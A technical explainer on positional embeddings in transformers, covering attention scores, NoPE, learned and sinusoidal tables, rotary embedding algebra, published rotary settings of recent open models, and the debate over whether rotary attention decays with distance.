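# Rotary and learned positional embeddings: how regular spacing affects which positions attention can tell apart

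## What attention computes and how position enters it

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most of the arithmetic in a layer treats each token separately, but attention moves information between tokens. Attention alone ignores word order, so designers add a signal for each token's position, called a positional embedding or positional encoding. GPT-3 and other older models use a learned table with one vector per position. Most current models, including LLaMA and Gemma, use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that grows with position. A model's ability to tell the 5,000th token from the 5,001st depends partly on how much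 the signal changes from one position to the next.

### Scores and weights

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the form of attention described here. A layer contains several attention heads that work side by side. Each head multiplies a token's vector by three trained matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the text and divides by √d, where d is the number of coordinates in a query (64 in the original model). The result is the attention score. A function named the softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

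weight on token j = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The head's output for the token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

If, in the sentence "dog ate man", the query of "ate" has a score of 2 with the key of "dog", 0 with the key of "ate" and 1 with the key of "man", then the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and the weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Reversing the sentence to "man ate dog" does not change the three scores, because each query and key comes from the token's vector alone. The weight on "dog" is again 0.67, and the output for "ate" is the same in both sentences, even though they differ in who ate whom.

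Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, writes the general rule as Attn(PX) = P·Attn(X), where the rows of X are the token vectors and P is any reordering of the rows. Shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way and changes nothing else. Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, proves by induction that this property carries over from each layer to the next, so adding layers does not remove it. Cirrincione states the theorem for any transformer without a positional signal, but the proof only works if every token can attend to every other. That is true of models such as BERT, which process a text in both directions, but not of models that generate text. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, accordingly describe bidirectional models without a positional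 signal as bags of words.

### The causal mask as a partial signal

A text generator predicts each token from the earlier ones, so training has to hide the later ones. Vaswani and colleagues did this with a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity and its weight therefore to zero. In the example, "ate" then attends only to the word before it and to itself. The weights are 0.88 and 0.12 in "dog ate man", and 0.73 and 0.27 in "man ate dog", so the two outputs now differ. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) uses "man ate dog" to make the same point. However, the mask provides only coarse information about order. In "dog ate man" and "ate dog man", the last token attends to the same three tokens, so its first-layer output is the same in both. The order of "dog" and "ate" can affect "man" only from the second layer on,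 where their vectors already contain information about the tokens before them.

Attention with no explicit positional signal is usually called NoPE. Kazemnejad and colleagues show how a masked NoPE model could still compute exact positions. If every token has the same key, the token at position t spreads its attention evenly, with weight 1/t on each of the t tokens it can attend to. If the token that marks the start of the text has a value of 1 and all other tokens have a value of 0, the output at position t is 1/t. The next part of the layer, a small network that works on one token at a time, can in principle convert this to t. The start token is essential because, in a text that consists only of one repeated token, every average is over identical values and the output is the same at every position.

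In *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) doubt that the construction is practical, because converting 1/t to t relies on a theorem about networks of unlimited size. The difference between 1/t and 1/(t + 1) falls from about 0.009 at t = 10 to about a millionth at t = 1,000, which gives their doubt some support.

Trained models do pick up the signal, though it seems to fade later in the sequence. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained causal language models with 1.3 billion parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.10 without positional embeddings and 13.05 with learned ones. For models that fill in blanks and have no causal mask, perplexity was 147.18 without positional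 embeddings and 4.06 with them. The causal models also used the order they had inferred. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a target, the loss on the target rose from about 4 to about 11. A small network trained to predict positions from the model's internal vectors was accurate near the start of a sequence but less accurate further on.

Some of this comes from the architecture and needs no training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports positional information in a causal model with random, frozen weights. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) reports that nearby tokens have more similar vectors than distant ones, in both trained and untrained models. This makes sense if neighbours average over almost the same tokens.

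A NoPE head cannot reliably attend to the token just before the current one. Barbero and colleagues prove this with repeated tokens. Copies with the same vector have the same key and therefore the same score, so no NoPE head can give one copy more weight than another.

### Sinusoids, tables and rotations

The original transformer adds a fixed vector to each token's vector before the first layer. At position m, pair i of the coordinates in this vector is

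sin(mθᵢ), cos(mθᵢ), with θᵢ = 10000^(−2i/d) and i = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

where d is, for this scheme, the width of the token vector. The frequency θᵢ is the number of radians that the pair turns per token, and the wavelength 2π/θᵢ is the number of tokens it needs for a full turn. Li compares the pairs to clocks that run at different speeds and gives the case d = 8, in which the frequencies are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The wavelengths are then about 6, 63, 628 and 6,283 tokens. The fast clock moves visibly between neighbours but soon repeats, and the slow one takes thousands of tokens to repeat but hardly moves between neighbours. A shift of k tokens turns each pair by kθᵢ wherever the shift begins, and Vaswani and colleagues hoped that this would make it easy for a model to attend by relative position.

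A learned position table leaves the choice of vectors to training. It is a matrix with one row per position, up to a fixed maximum, and the model adds row pₘ to the vector eₘ of the token at position m. Vaswani and colleagues tried this too and got nearly identical results. With either kind of added vector, the first-layer score between positions m and n multiplies out into four terms, which Kazemnejad and colleagues write in full (leaving aside the division by √d):

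eₘᵀMeₙ + eₘᵀMpₙ + pₘᵀMeₙ + pₘᵀMpₙ

M is the product of the trained query and key matrices. Only the last term is purely positional, and even there M sits between the two position vectors. A similarity curve plots the similarity of two position signals against the distance between them. Because it leaves out M, the curve describes the signals but does not determine how a head uses them.

RoPE adds no vector. The research group EleutherAI, whose 2021 post brought Jianlin Su's method to a wider audience, puts the contrast simply: sinusoidal embeddings add a term and rotary embeddings multiply by one. In every layer, the head splits its queries and keys into pairs of coordinates. It rotates pair i of the query at position m by the angle mθᵢ and pair i of the key at position n by nθᵢ, with

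θᵢ = base^(−2i/d)

Here d is the number of coordinates in a query, and the base was originally 10,000. The values stay unrotated. If R(α) stands for a rotation by α, the contribution of one pair to the dot product is

(R(mθ)q)ᵀ (R(nθ)k) = qᵀ R(mθ)ᵀ R(nθ) k
= qᵀ R((n − m)θ) k

because the transpose of a rotation is the same rotation backwards, and a turn back by mθ followed by a turn forward by nθ is a turn by (n − m)θ. The two positions have dropped out, and only the distance between them is left. The same query and key get the same score at positions 5 and 3 as at positions 105 and 103.

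It helps to write the whole score as a sum of waves:

score = Σᵢ aᵢ cos((m − n)θᵢ + φᵢ)

The amplitude aᵢ is the length of the query pair times the length of the key pair, divided by √d, and φᵢ is the angle from the key pair to the query pair before rotation. Content thus sets the height and starting point of each wave, and position sets how far along the wave a key falls. *LLM Biases* (2026) uses this form to write the score gap between two positions as a sum of cosine differences.

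For a given query and key, the score depends on distance alone, but the attention weight also depends somewhat on absolute position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) explain in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that a causal mask gives the softmax denominator more terms for later queries, so the weight can vary with absolute position even when the score does not. Queries and keys can also carry traces of absolute position from earlier layers. In Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, they measured how much absolute position adds to a prediction from distance alone, and found that the effect was overwhelmingly in the first five tokens and small beyond the first 25. They attribute between 49% and 80% of the effect in those first five tokens to the mask. That split is less secure than the algebra, because they define their measure on the scores before the softmax,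 and so before the denominator is applied.

### Three senses of "regular"

People call these signals regular for three reasons that have little to do with one another.

In RoPE and in the sinusoidal scheme, each pair of dimensions turns by a fixed angle from one position to the next. A pair that turns 0.1 radians between positions 1 and 2 also turns 0.1 radians between positions 5,000 and 5,001. EleutherAI's derivation shows that RoPE needs these equal steps for the attention score to depend on position only through the distance m − n.

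The frequencies form a geometric series in which each is base^(−2/d) times the one before, or one tenth of it in Li's example. The derivation doesn't require this, since position would affect the score only through distance for any list of frequencies. Li also notes that 10,000 is not the only mathematically correct base. Raising the base slows the rotation of every pair except the fastest, but each pair still rotates by a constant angle per token.

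For a learned table, "regular" instead means that neighbouring rows are similar (smooth) or that rows resemble each other at fixed intervals (periodic). The architecture doesn't constrain the difference between adjacent rows, so any such pattern has to come from training. Cirrincione conjectures that training places nearby positions closer together than distant ones if the typical words at each position also change gradually, but proves this only for an idealised kind of training in which the network behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters.

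### Two strengths of "distinguish"

In the weakest sense, a model can distinguish two positions if their signals are not identical. RoPE meets this standard. Its fastest pair turns 1 radian per token, so it would return exactly to its starting angle after n tokens only if n were a multiple of 2π, and no whole number other than zero is. Barbero and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the other frequencies, as long as they are algebraic numbers. For learned tables, Cirrincione proves that no two positions share a vector at the best possible setting of the table, provided that different positions hold different words on average, swapping two positions makes predictions worse, and the attention matrix does not erase the difference. These conditions seem mild, but real training may not reach the best possible setting, and the theorem gives no minimum distance between the vectors.

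The encodings of two positions can differ by too little for attention to use. After 44 tokens, the fastest rotary pair has made seven full turns plus 0.018 radians, about one degree. A head that relied on this pair alone could barely tell that position from the starting one.

In the more demanding sense, attention tells two positions apart only if their scores differ enough to give them clearly different weights. The softmax determines how large that difference must be. If two keys' scores for the same query differ by g (after the division by √d), their weights have the ratio e^g, because the softmax denominator cancels. With only two keys, a gap of 0.1 gives a ratio of 1.11 and weights of 52% and 48%, which hardly separates them. A gap of 2.3 gives a tenfold ratio, with weights of 91% and 9%. Long texts require larger gaps because more keys share the weight. A key that scores 2.3 above each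 of 1,000 other keys with equal scores receives only 1% of the weight, and it needs a gap of about 6.9 to receive half.

Large enough query and key vectors can turn the weaker kind of distinction into the stronger. Barbero and colleagues prove that a RoPE head, in a text of any fixed length, can put all but an arbitrarily small share of its weight on the preceding token. Their construction makes all keys identical and sets the query equal to the key turned back by one step, so the score peaks at a distance of one. Lengthening the queries and keys multiplies every score gap, so in exact arithmetic any nonzero gap can produce an arbitrarily large weight ratio. The length needed depends on the frequency. A pair of dimensions with amplitude 10 that turns 1 radian per token can produce a neighbour gap, the change in score when a key moves by one position, of up to 9.6. At 0.001 radians per token,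 the same amplitude produces a gap of at most 0.01, which corresponds to a weight ratio of 1.01.

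## Spacing in the encodings of deployed models

BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) both have a learned position table, with 512 rows in BERT and 1,024 in GPT-2. A token beyond the last row has no position vector. Researchers have to measure the trained weights to find out how far apart neighbouring rows are. Rotary models are easier to describe because a few numbers in a configuration file fix the angle of every rotary pair at every position.

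According to Li, text generators with public weights have mostly used RoPE since 2022. Exceptions include BLOOM, which lowers each attention score by a penalty that grows with the distance between tokens. RoPE settings also differ greatly between models.

### Published settings

The table below covers nine models whose weights are public. A head with 128 rotated dimensions has 64 rotary pairs. Frequency rescaling here means any change to the frequencies other than the choice of base. Developers mostly use it to run a model on longer texts than it was first trained on. YaRN, a common method, slows the slow pairs further and leaves the fast ones unchanged.

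Li compiled the settings of Qwen3.6, GLM-5 and Meituan's LongCat-Flash from technical reports and configuration files up to August 2026. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveys Gemma 3, SmolLM3 and the Llama models. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives the rotated dimensions and base of Llama 3, and *Short Data, Long Context* (Huber, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives those of Llama 4 Scout. The DeepSeek-V4 row combines Hugging Face's documentation page *DeepSeek-V4* with NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4*. The context length of Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, and its other settings come from Li.

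| Model | Context (tokens) | Rotated dimensions per head | Base | Frequency rescaling | Left unrotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 128K | 128 of 128 | 500,000 | slow pairs slowed further | nothing |
| Gemma 3 | 128K | all | raised in global layers | all pairs slowed equally, in global layers | nothing |
| SmolLM3 | 128K | all, in rotary layers | 1.5 to 5 million | YaRN beyond 64K | every fourth layer |
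| Llama 4 Scout | 10M | 128 of 128, in rotary layers | 500,000 | – | some layers |
| Qwen3.6 | 262K | part of each head | 10 million | optional YaRN, to about 1M | rest of each head; linear-attention layers |
| GLM-5 | – | 64 of 256 | 1 million | – | 192 dimensions per head |
| LongCat-Flash | 131K | 64 of 192 | 10 million | – | 128 dimensions per head |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1,048,576 | 64 of 512 | 10,000 (main attention); 160,000 (compressed branches) | YaRN, factor 16, in compressed branches | 448 dimensions per head |
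| Kimi K3 | 1,048,576 | 0 | none | none | everything |

A dash marks a setting not listed by Li, by Mo and colleagues, or by Huber and colleagues. Mo and colleagues class the rescaling in Llama 3.1 as YaRN, but Meta's configuration file specifies a different rule that works similarly. The newer Qwen3.8-27B keeps both the partial rotation and the context of 262,144 tokens, according to the entry for a fine-tuned version in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka.

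The context column gives the maximum length each model accepts, which can be much longer than the texts it trained on. Mo and colleagues report that Meta pretrained Llama 4 Scout with a context length of 256K tokens and extends it to 10 million by rescaling attention scores when the model runs.

The developers of the leading closed models do not publish these settings. Li notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 does not describe the model's positional encoding, and that Alibaba had released no configuration for Qwen3.8-Max by August 2026. Li also warns against guessing the settings from a long context window or from an older model in the same family. The table supports that warning, since LongCat-Flash and Llama 3.1 have nearly the same context window, but their bases differ by a factor of 20.

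### Turns per pair in Llama 3.1

Researchers have studied Llama 3.1 more than any other model in the table, and its arithmetic is simple because every dimension rotates. Wu and colleagues calculate how far the fastest and slowest of its 64 dimension pairs turn over 32,768 tokens. The fastest pair rotates 1 radian per token and makes about 5,215 full turns (32,768/2π). The slowest rotates about 2.5 millionths of a radian per token and makes about 0.01 of a turn, or less than five degrees.

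The same calculation for a few pairs in between, with the original base of 10,000 alongside, gives these numbers of turns within 32,768 tokens:

| Pair (of 0 to 63) | Base 10,000 | Base 500,000 | Slowed by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,215 | 5,215 | 1 |
| 16 | 522 | 196 | 2.7 |
| 32 | 52 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| 48 | 5.2 | 0.28 | 19 |
| 63 | 0.60 | 0.013 | 47 |

A pair completes a full turn if its wavelength, 2π · base^(i/64), is no longer than the text. With a base of 500,000, pairs 0 to 41 complete a turn and the remaining 22 of the 64 do not. With a base of 10,000, all but the last 4 pairs complete one.

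Each frequency is about 0.87 times the previous one at base 10,000 and about 0.81 times at base 500,000, so the slowdown from a larger base grows from pair to pair. The same 64 pairs cover a wider range of speeds at the larger base, so fewer of them are fast. At base 10,000, 17 pairs turn at least 0.1 radians per token, which is a full turn in 63 tokens or fewer. Only 12 pairs turn that fast at base 500,000.

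A larger base makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart using pairs such as pair 32. If a query and key give this pair an amplitude of 10, moving the key by one position can change the score by up to 0.1 at base 10,000, but only by up to 0.014 at base 500,000. These changes alter the attention weight by factors of up to 1.11 and 1.01. A trained model may not need pair 32 to separate neighbouring positions, since the larger base hardly changes the fastest pairs. The count of fast pairs shows how many are available to a head, but the head may use very few of them.

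In exchange, a larger base gives the model signals that do not repeat over long distances. Huber and colleagues say the purpose is to keep the angles from wrapping around within the context. At Llama 3.1's full length of 131,072 tokens, even the slowest pair would turn 2.4 times with a base of 10,000. With a base of 500,000, before any rescaling, 15 pairs stay within a single turn. Liu (2026), in *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation*, turns this into a lower limit on the base by requiring the context to be shorter than 2π times the base, which is about 63,000 tokens for a base of 10,000.

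The slowest pair in Llama 3.1 turns so little over 32,768 tokens that its contribution to the score barely changes, so it works almost like an unrotated pair. Attention can use it to compare the content of two tokens at any distance in the text.

### How the base rose

Meta's Code Llama was an early case of raising the rotary base. In 2023 Meta took Llama 2, which had a base of 10,000 and a context of 4K tokens, raised the base to 1 million, and continued training on sequences of 16K tokens. It then tested the model on texts of up to 100K tokens. Alibaba also raised the base from 10,000 to 1 million in Qwen2 while extending its context from 4K to 32K tokens. Llama 3 has a base of 500,000 at all three sizes.

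Mo and colleagues call this practice adaptive base frequency and trace it through many later models. InternLM2's base increased from 50,000 to 1 million to reach 32K tokens, and Phi-4 used a base of about 250,000 for 16K. Qwen2.5-1M's base reached 10 million, in five stages that ended at 256K tokens. Changing the positional signal when the model runs then extended its context to about 1 million tokens without increasing the base further.

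No single rule relates base to context length in these models. InternLM2 has four times the base of Phi-4 for twice the context. LongCat-Flash first had a base of 10 million, but the later 2601 version has 1 million. DeepSeek instead used YaRN to extend DeepSeek-V2 and V3 from 4K to 128K tokens. DeepSeek-V4 still uses a base of 10,000 in the layers that attend only to the latest 128 tokens, where a larger base would only slow the rotation of the useful pairs of dimensions. The branches that attend further back use a base of 160,000, and YaRN stretches their original range of 65,536 positions by a factor of 16 to the advertised 1,048,576.

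Developers often raise the base partway through training, and Huber and colleagues tested whether the timing matters. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters first on sequences of 2,048 tokens and then on sequences of 128,000. Models that kept a base of 10,000 throughout were the worst at finding information in long texts. Those that switched from 10,000 to 500,000 for the second stage did best on average, ahead of those that used 500,000 from the start. Huber and colleagues attribute this to the range of rotation angles at each stage, because many pairs of dimensions barely rotate over short sequences when the base is large.

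However, the long sequences consisted of short documents packed together, and tokens in different documents could not attend to one another. The tests also rewarded retrieval. The experiment therefore supports using a larger base to attend to distant tokens, but it provides little evidence about whether the model can distinguish two adjacent tokens at that distance.

### Why some dimensions stay unrotated

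GLM-5, LongCat-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 rotate only 64 dimensions of each head. In the first two, the reason is largely the cost of memory. A text generator stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and in long texts this store becomes very large. DeepSeek-V2 introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores one short vector c per token instead and rebuilds the keys from it with a trained matrix W. Without rotation, the score (leaving aside the division by √d) is

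qᵀ(Wc) = (Wᵀq)ᵀc

The head can calculate Wᵀq once for each query and compare the result directly with every stored vector, so it never has to rebuild the keys. With RoPE, a rotation stands between q and W:

qᵀ R((n − m)θ) W c

The rotation differs from key to key, so no single vector Wᵀq works for all keys. MLA models avoid this problem by splitting each query and key into a small rotated part, which supplies position, and a larger unrotated part, which supplies content and can still use one Wᵀq for every key.

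The score is then the sum of two parts, one that does not depend on distance and one that is a sum of waves as before. A match in the unrotated dimensions adds the same amount to the score at a distance of 10 tokens as at 100,000. In standard RoPE, the rotation of the faster pairs can cancel a good match at some distances.

The spacing again makes nearby positions harder to tell apart. GLM-5 has 32 rotary pairs and a base of 1 million, and only 6 of the pairs turn at least 0.1 radians per token. LongCat-Flash, with its original base of 10 million, has 5 such pairs, and Llama 3.1 has 12.

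DeepSeek-V4 no longer uses MLA but keeps the partial rotation. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model stores a single vector as both key and value, so rotating the key also rotates the value, and the head's output would otherwise carry traces of absolute position. To remove them, DeepSeek rotates the last 64 dimensions of the output backwards by the query's own position, so each stored vector's contribution depends on its distance from the query. DeepSeek also stores the rotated dimensions in 16-bit numbers and the others in 8-bit numbers, which nearly halves the memory compared with using 16 bits for everything.

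The spacing of the angles matters less in DeepSeek-V4 than in the other models because the model merges tokens before it compares them. Some layers combine every 4 tokens of the earlier text into one stored vector, and others combine every 128. A query cannot give two tokens from the same group separate attention weights, whatever the base. Trained biases for each slot in a group can preserve some information about order during merging. A separate branch keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, so exact position is much easier to recover for recent tokens than for distant ones. DeepSeek says it added this branch because a query could not otherwise attend to the other tokens in its own group, and because recent tokens usually matter more.

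### Why some layers have no rotation at all

Other designers leave whole layers unrotated. In SmolLM3 every fourth layer is a NoPE layer, and Llama 4 Scout also alternates between rotary and NoPE layers. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes a trend towards using RoPE in local layers, which attend to a short window, and NoPE in global layers, which attend to the whole text. RoPE suits local layers because its fast pairs clearly distinguish neighbouring positions within a short window. NoPE suits global layers because they can match content at any distance without using rotation angles that were absent from training.

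Raschka says that NoPE works better at new sequence lengths but gives a weaker signal for position, and that the weaker signal is why most models use it only in some layers. The early evidence that it works better at new lengths was also thin for models of this size. It came mainly from experiments by Kazemnejad and colleagues, whose models Raschka puts at around 100 million parameters.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, has no explicit positional signal in any layer. Raschka knows of no earlier frontier model without one. According to SGLang, a project that develops software for running language models, K3's 93 layers consist of 23 blocks of three Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) layers and one MLA layer, followed by a final MLA layer. KDA processes the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. At each token, it fades the summary by an amount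 that can differ for each coordinate, then adds the new token. Order affects the result because older tokens have had more time to fade.

The MLA layers then compare content alone. *Chimera* (2026), which uses the same kind of layers to generate images, describes this as RoPE with every frequency set to zero. But the vectors these layers compare have already passed through KDA, so two copies of the same word can have different keys depending on what came before them. The proof by Barbero and colleagues about repeated tokens in NoPE models therefore does not carry over directly. *Chimera* still adds short convolutions, which mix each position with its close neighbours, because in its analysis, heads used RoPE to select positions mainly at short range.

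Moonshot's practical reason for the design is that developers have no rotary frequencies to rescale when they extend the context. Li reports that Moonshot trained the model up to 1 million tokens without rescaling. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, keeps the 69 KDA layers and replaces the 24 MLA layers with ones that select up to 2,048 earlier tokens per query. It is less clear whether the running summary preserves exact positions over distances of up to a million tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that Moonshot supports the million-token window with benchmark scores but reports no diagnostics of the attention mechanism itself.

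## The geometry of similarity between positions

A rotary model's frequencies determine how similar two positions are for a head that weights every pair of dimensions equally and whose query and key are aligned before rotation. Trained heads rarely meet these conditions, and much of the disagreement about RoPE comes from applying this simple case to every head.

### Why every step is the same

RoPE turns a given pair of coordinates by the same angle at every step. A more general argument by a researcher at the trading firm Jane Street shows why a designer has little choice about this if two conditions hold. The encoding must multiply each query and key by a matrix that depends on its position, and the score must depend on position only through the distance between the query and the key.

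Let F(m) be the matrix for a query at position m and G(n) the matrix for a key at position n. The score is qᵀA(m − n)k, with A(m − n) = F(m)ᵀG(n). At distance zero the encoding should change nothing, so F(s)ᵀG(s) is the identity matrix for every position s. The two matrices are then inverses, and G(s)F(s)ᵀ is the identity as well. For any three positions,

A(m − s) A(s − n) = F(m)ᵀ G(s) F(s)ᵀ G(n)
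= F(m)ᵀ G(n) = A(m − n)

A distance of D is D single steps, so A(D) = A(1)^D. Moving a key D tokens further away means multiplying D times by the same matrix, A(1), wherever in the text the move begins.

The designer can still choose the matrix A(1). The matrix can shrink some coordinates at each step, which makes the score fade exponentially with distance. It can also rotate pairs of coordinates, or rotate and shrink them together, as in the RetNet and Mamba-3 architectures. A less common type of matrix adds terms that grow linearly with distance, and with extra coordinates it can reproduce the distance penalty that BLOOM uses.

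RoPE only rotates vectors, which leaves their lengths unchanged, so the rotation matrix does not itself shrink scores as distance grows. If a RoPE score falls with distance, it is because pairs of dimensions rotate at different speeds and their contributions to the score move out of phase.

### The similarity curve

Take a head whose query and key are the same vector, with equal length in each of its P rotary pairs. Every wave in the score then starts at its peak. The score at distance D, as a share of the score at distance zero, is

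K(D) = (1/P) Σᵢ cos(Dθᵢ)

This is the similarity curve for equally weighted, aligned pairs, and also the cosine similarity of two sinusoidal position vectors D positions apart.

With 64 pairs and a base of 10,000, the frequency drops tenfold every 16 pairs. At distance D, pairs with frequencies far below 1/D have hardly turned, and each contributes almost 1 to the sum. Pairs with frequencies far above 1/D have turned through many different angles, so their cosines largely cancel. K(D) is therefore close to the share of pairs that have not turned much. Each tenfold increase in distance removes another 16 pairs from that group, a quarter of the total.

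With many pairs, the average approaches an integral over a continuous range of frequencies. Su (2021), in *Tracing the Origins of Sinusoidal Position Encoding*, used this form for sinusoidal vectors, and *KV-Latent* (2025) derives it for RoPE:

K(D) ≈ ∫₀¹ cos(D · base^(−t)) dt

Substituting u = D · base^(−t) turns this into 1/ln(base) times the integral of cos(u)/u from D/base to D. For distances above about 10 and well below the base, the result is close to a simple logarithmic rule, in which 0.58 is Euler's constant:

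K(D) ≈ 1 − (ln D + 0.58) / ln(base)

The exact sum for 64 pairs stays near the rule but wobbles around it:

| Distance (tokens) | Exact K(D), base 10,000 | Rule, base 10,000 | Rule, base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

Because of the wobble, the curve does not fall at every step. At base 10,000, for example, K rises from 0.512 at a distance of 41 tokens to 0.542 at a distance of 44.

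Geometric spacing produces the logarithmic shape, but a decline doesn't require it. Su notes that the integral shrinks with distance for almost any smooth, steadily changing list of frequencies. In the same post he calls 10,000 a compromise with no special significance and says he would probably have picked 1,000. In a second post, *Rotary Position Embedding with Diverse Strengths* (2021), he reports that when he trained the frequencies, starting from the usual values, they hardly changed. He gives no figures, and the small changes could mean either that the starting values were good or that the training signal for them was weak.

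### The first step of the curve

For neighbouring tokens, what matters is how far the curve drops between distance 0 and distance 1. *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?* (2026) expands the curve for short distances. With equal weights the expansion is

K(D) ≈ 1 − ½ · (average of θᵢ²) · D²

A larger base shrinks the average of θᵢ², which flattens the top of the curve. The exact sums for 64 pairs give 1 − K(1) = 0.0298 at base 10,000 and 0.0221 at base 500,000. Making the base 50 times larger therefore reduces the separation between neighbours by only about a quarter, because the separation depends on the logarithm of the base.

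Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, reached a similar conclusion when they extended Llama 2 to 32,768 tokens. They suggest judging an encoding by the distance between its two closest position images, where an image is a fixed vector rotated to a given position. They prove that the sine of the angle between consecutive images, under their definition of that angle, scales with 1/ln(base). This gives 0.109 at base 10,000 and 0.076 at base 500,000. Their proof states the limit for a sum over pairs when it should be an average, but the comparison between bases still holds after the correction.

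The alternative Xiong and colleagues tested slows all pairs equally, including the fastest. Slowing them by a factor of 4 reduces the paper's measure to 0.027 and reduces 1 − K(1) much further, from 0.0298 to 0.0019. They hypothesize that this is why raising the base gave better results on their tasks, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

### Does attention decay with distance?

The people who introduced RoPE presented decay as one of its advantages. According to Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, the dot product of a query and a key decays as the distance between them grows, which suits language because distant words usually have less to do with each other. Their proof treats each pair of coordinates as a complex number and rearranges the sum to obtain an upper bound:

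|score| ≤ (largest |hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ|) × Σⱼ |Sⱼ|

Here hᵢ contains the amplitude and starting angle of pair i, with a zero added after the last pair. Sⱼ is the sum of the first j rotations, each with amplitude 1. Su and colleagues plot the average size of Sⱼ against distance. The average falls, with some fluctuation, from about 20 to about 8 within 250 tokens.

The argument has a gap, because an upper bound can fall while the score beneath it stays level or rises. The bound is also too loose to be very useful. Suppose all 64 pairs are aligned with amplitude 1 (ignoring the division by √d). The score then cannot exceed 64 at any distance, but the bound at 250 tokens is still roughly 64 × 8, or 500. The aligned score does fall in this case, but the reason comes from the integral rather than the bound.

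Barbero and colleagues argue that decay is unlikely to be the main reason why RoPE works, and they prove two propositions against it. The first is that for any nonzero query and any distance r, there is a key whose score peaks exactly at r. The construction turns each pair of the query by r times its frequency and uses the result as the key. If ψᵢ is pair i of the query, the score at distance D is

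Σᵢ |ψᵢ|² cos((D − r)θᵢ)

All the cosines equal 1 when D = r. If the lengths are equal in every pair, the score follows the similarity curve K, shifted so that its peak is at r. If r is 1,000, the score tends to rise over the first thousand tokens of distance. The peak is as sharp as one at distance zero, because the keys next to the target score lower by the same fraction, 1 − K(1). The previous-token head is the case r = 1.

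Barbero and colleagues' second proposition is that when the coordinates of queries and keys are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance. This alone is weak evidence against a decline with distance, because scores that shrank towards zero would have the same average. But their proof also implies that the scores have the same spread at every distance, because rotating such a random key gives another random key with the same distribution. In simulations, they found that scores declined with distance when every coordinate of the query and key was 1, but not when the coordinates were random. They also found no clear decline for a single random query and key held fixed while the distance varied.

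The disagreement is about the starting angles φᵢ. If they are all near zero, rotation can at first only move the pairs out of alignment, but a pair that starts out of alignment can be rotated closer to it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves a version of the decay claim for heads that use only slowly rotating dimensions, where the rotation stays small enough for the cosine to keep falling. Even there, the effect is much weaker than that of an explicit distance penalty. As Li notes, a general tendency to decline does not imply a lower score for every query, key, head and distance.

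A narrower form of decay than originally claimed does hold on average. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* examines how the preference for similar tokens over random ones weakens with distance. The similarity curve also describes this decay. Suppose the query's coordinates are independent with equal variance, a random key has the same distribution, and a similar key equals the query plus noise. The average difference between the similar key's score and the random key's score is then proportional to K(D). As K(D) falls, the head becomes worse at recognising a match, although the typical size of its scores need not change.

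For a fixed query and key, the RoPE score cannot decay permanently with distance. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) proves that the score is a bounded oscillation with finitely many frequencies. It therefore eventually returns arbitrarily close to any value it has already taken, though with 64 dimension pairs the distance required can be far longer than any text.

*GeoPE* (2025), which extends RoPE to multidimensional data, still calls decay with distance a key inductive bias of RoPE. It infers this decay from the fact that certain sums of cosines stay bounded, but a bounded sum need not shrink as distance grows.

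### Starting angles in trained heads

An all-ones vector and a random vector are both poor models of a trained head. *TriAttention* (2026) examined queries and keys before rotation and found that, in most heads, they cluster tightly around a fixed nonzero vector. It measures the clustering by dividing the length of the average vector by their average length, so a score of 1 means all the vectors point the same way. About 90% of the heads in Qwen3-8B score above 0.95, and the results are almost the same for mathematics, code and chat.

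If a head's queries and keys barely vary, its amplitudes and starting angles barely vary either. The score then depends mostly on distance, and one can estimate it from the average query and the average key. *TriAttention* estimated scores this way for all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on a text of about 10,000 tokens, and repeated the test on models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The mean correlation between estimated and actual scores was above 0.5 in each model. The estimated score peaks at short distances for some heads and at long distances for others, as the construction by Barbero and colleagues allows.

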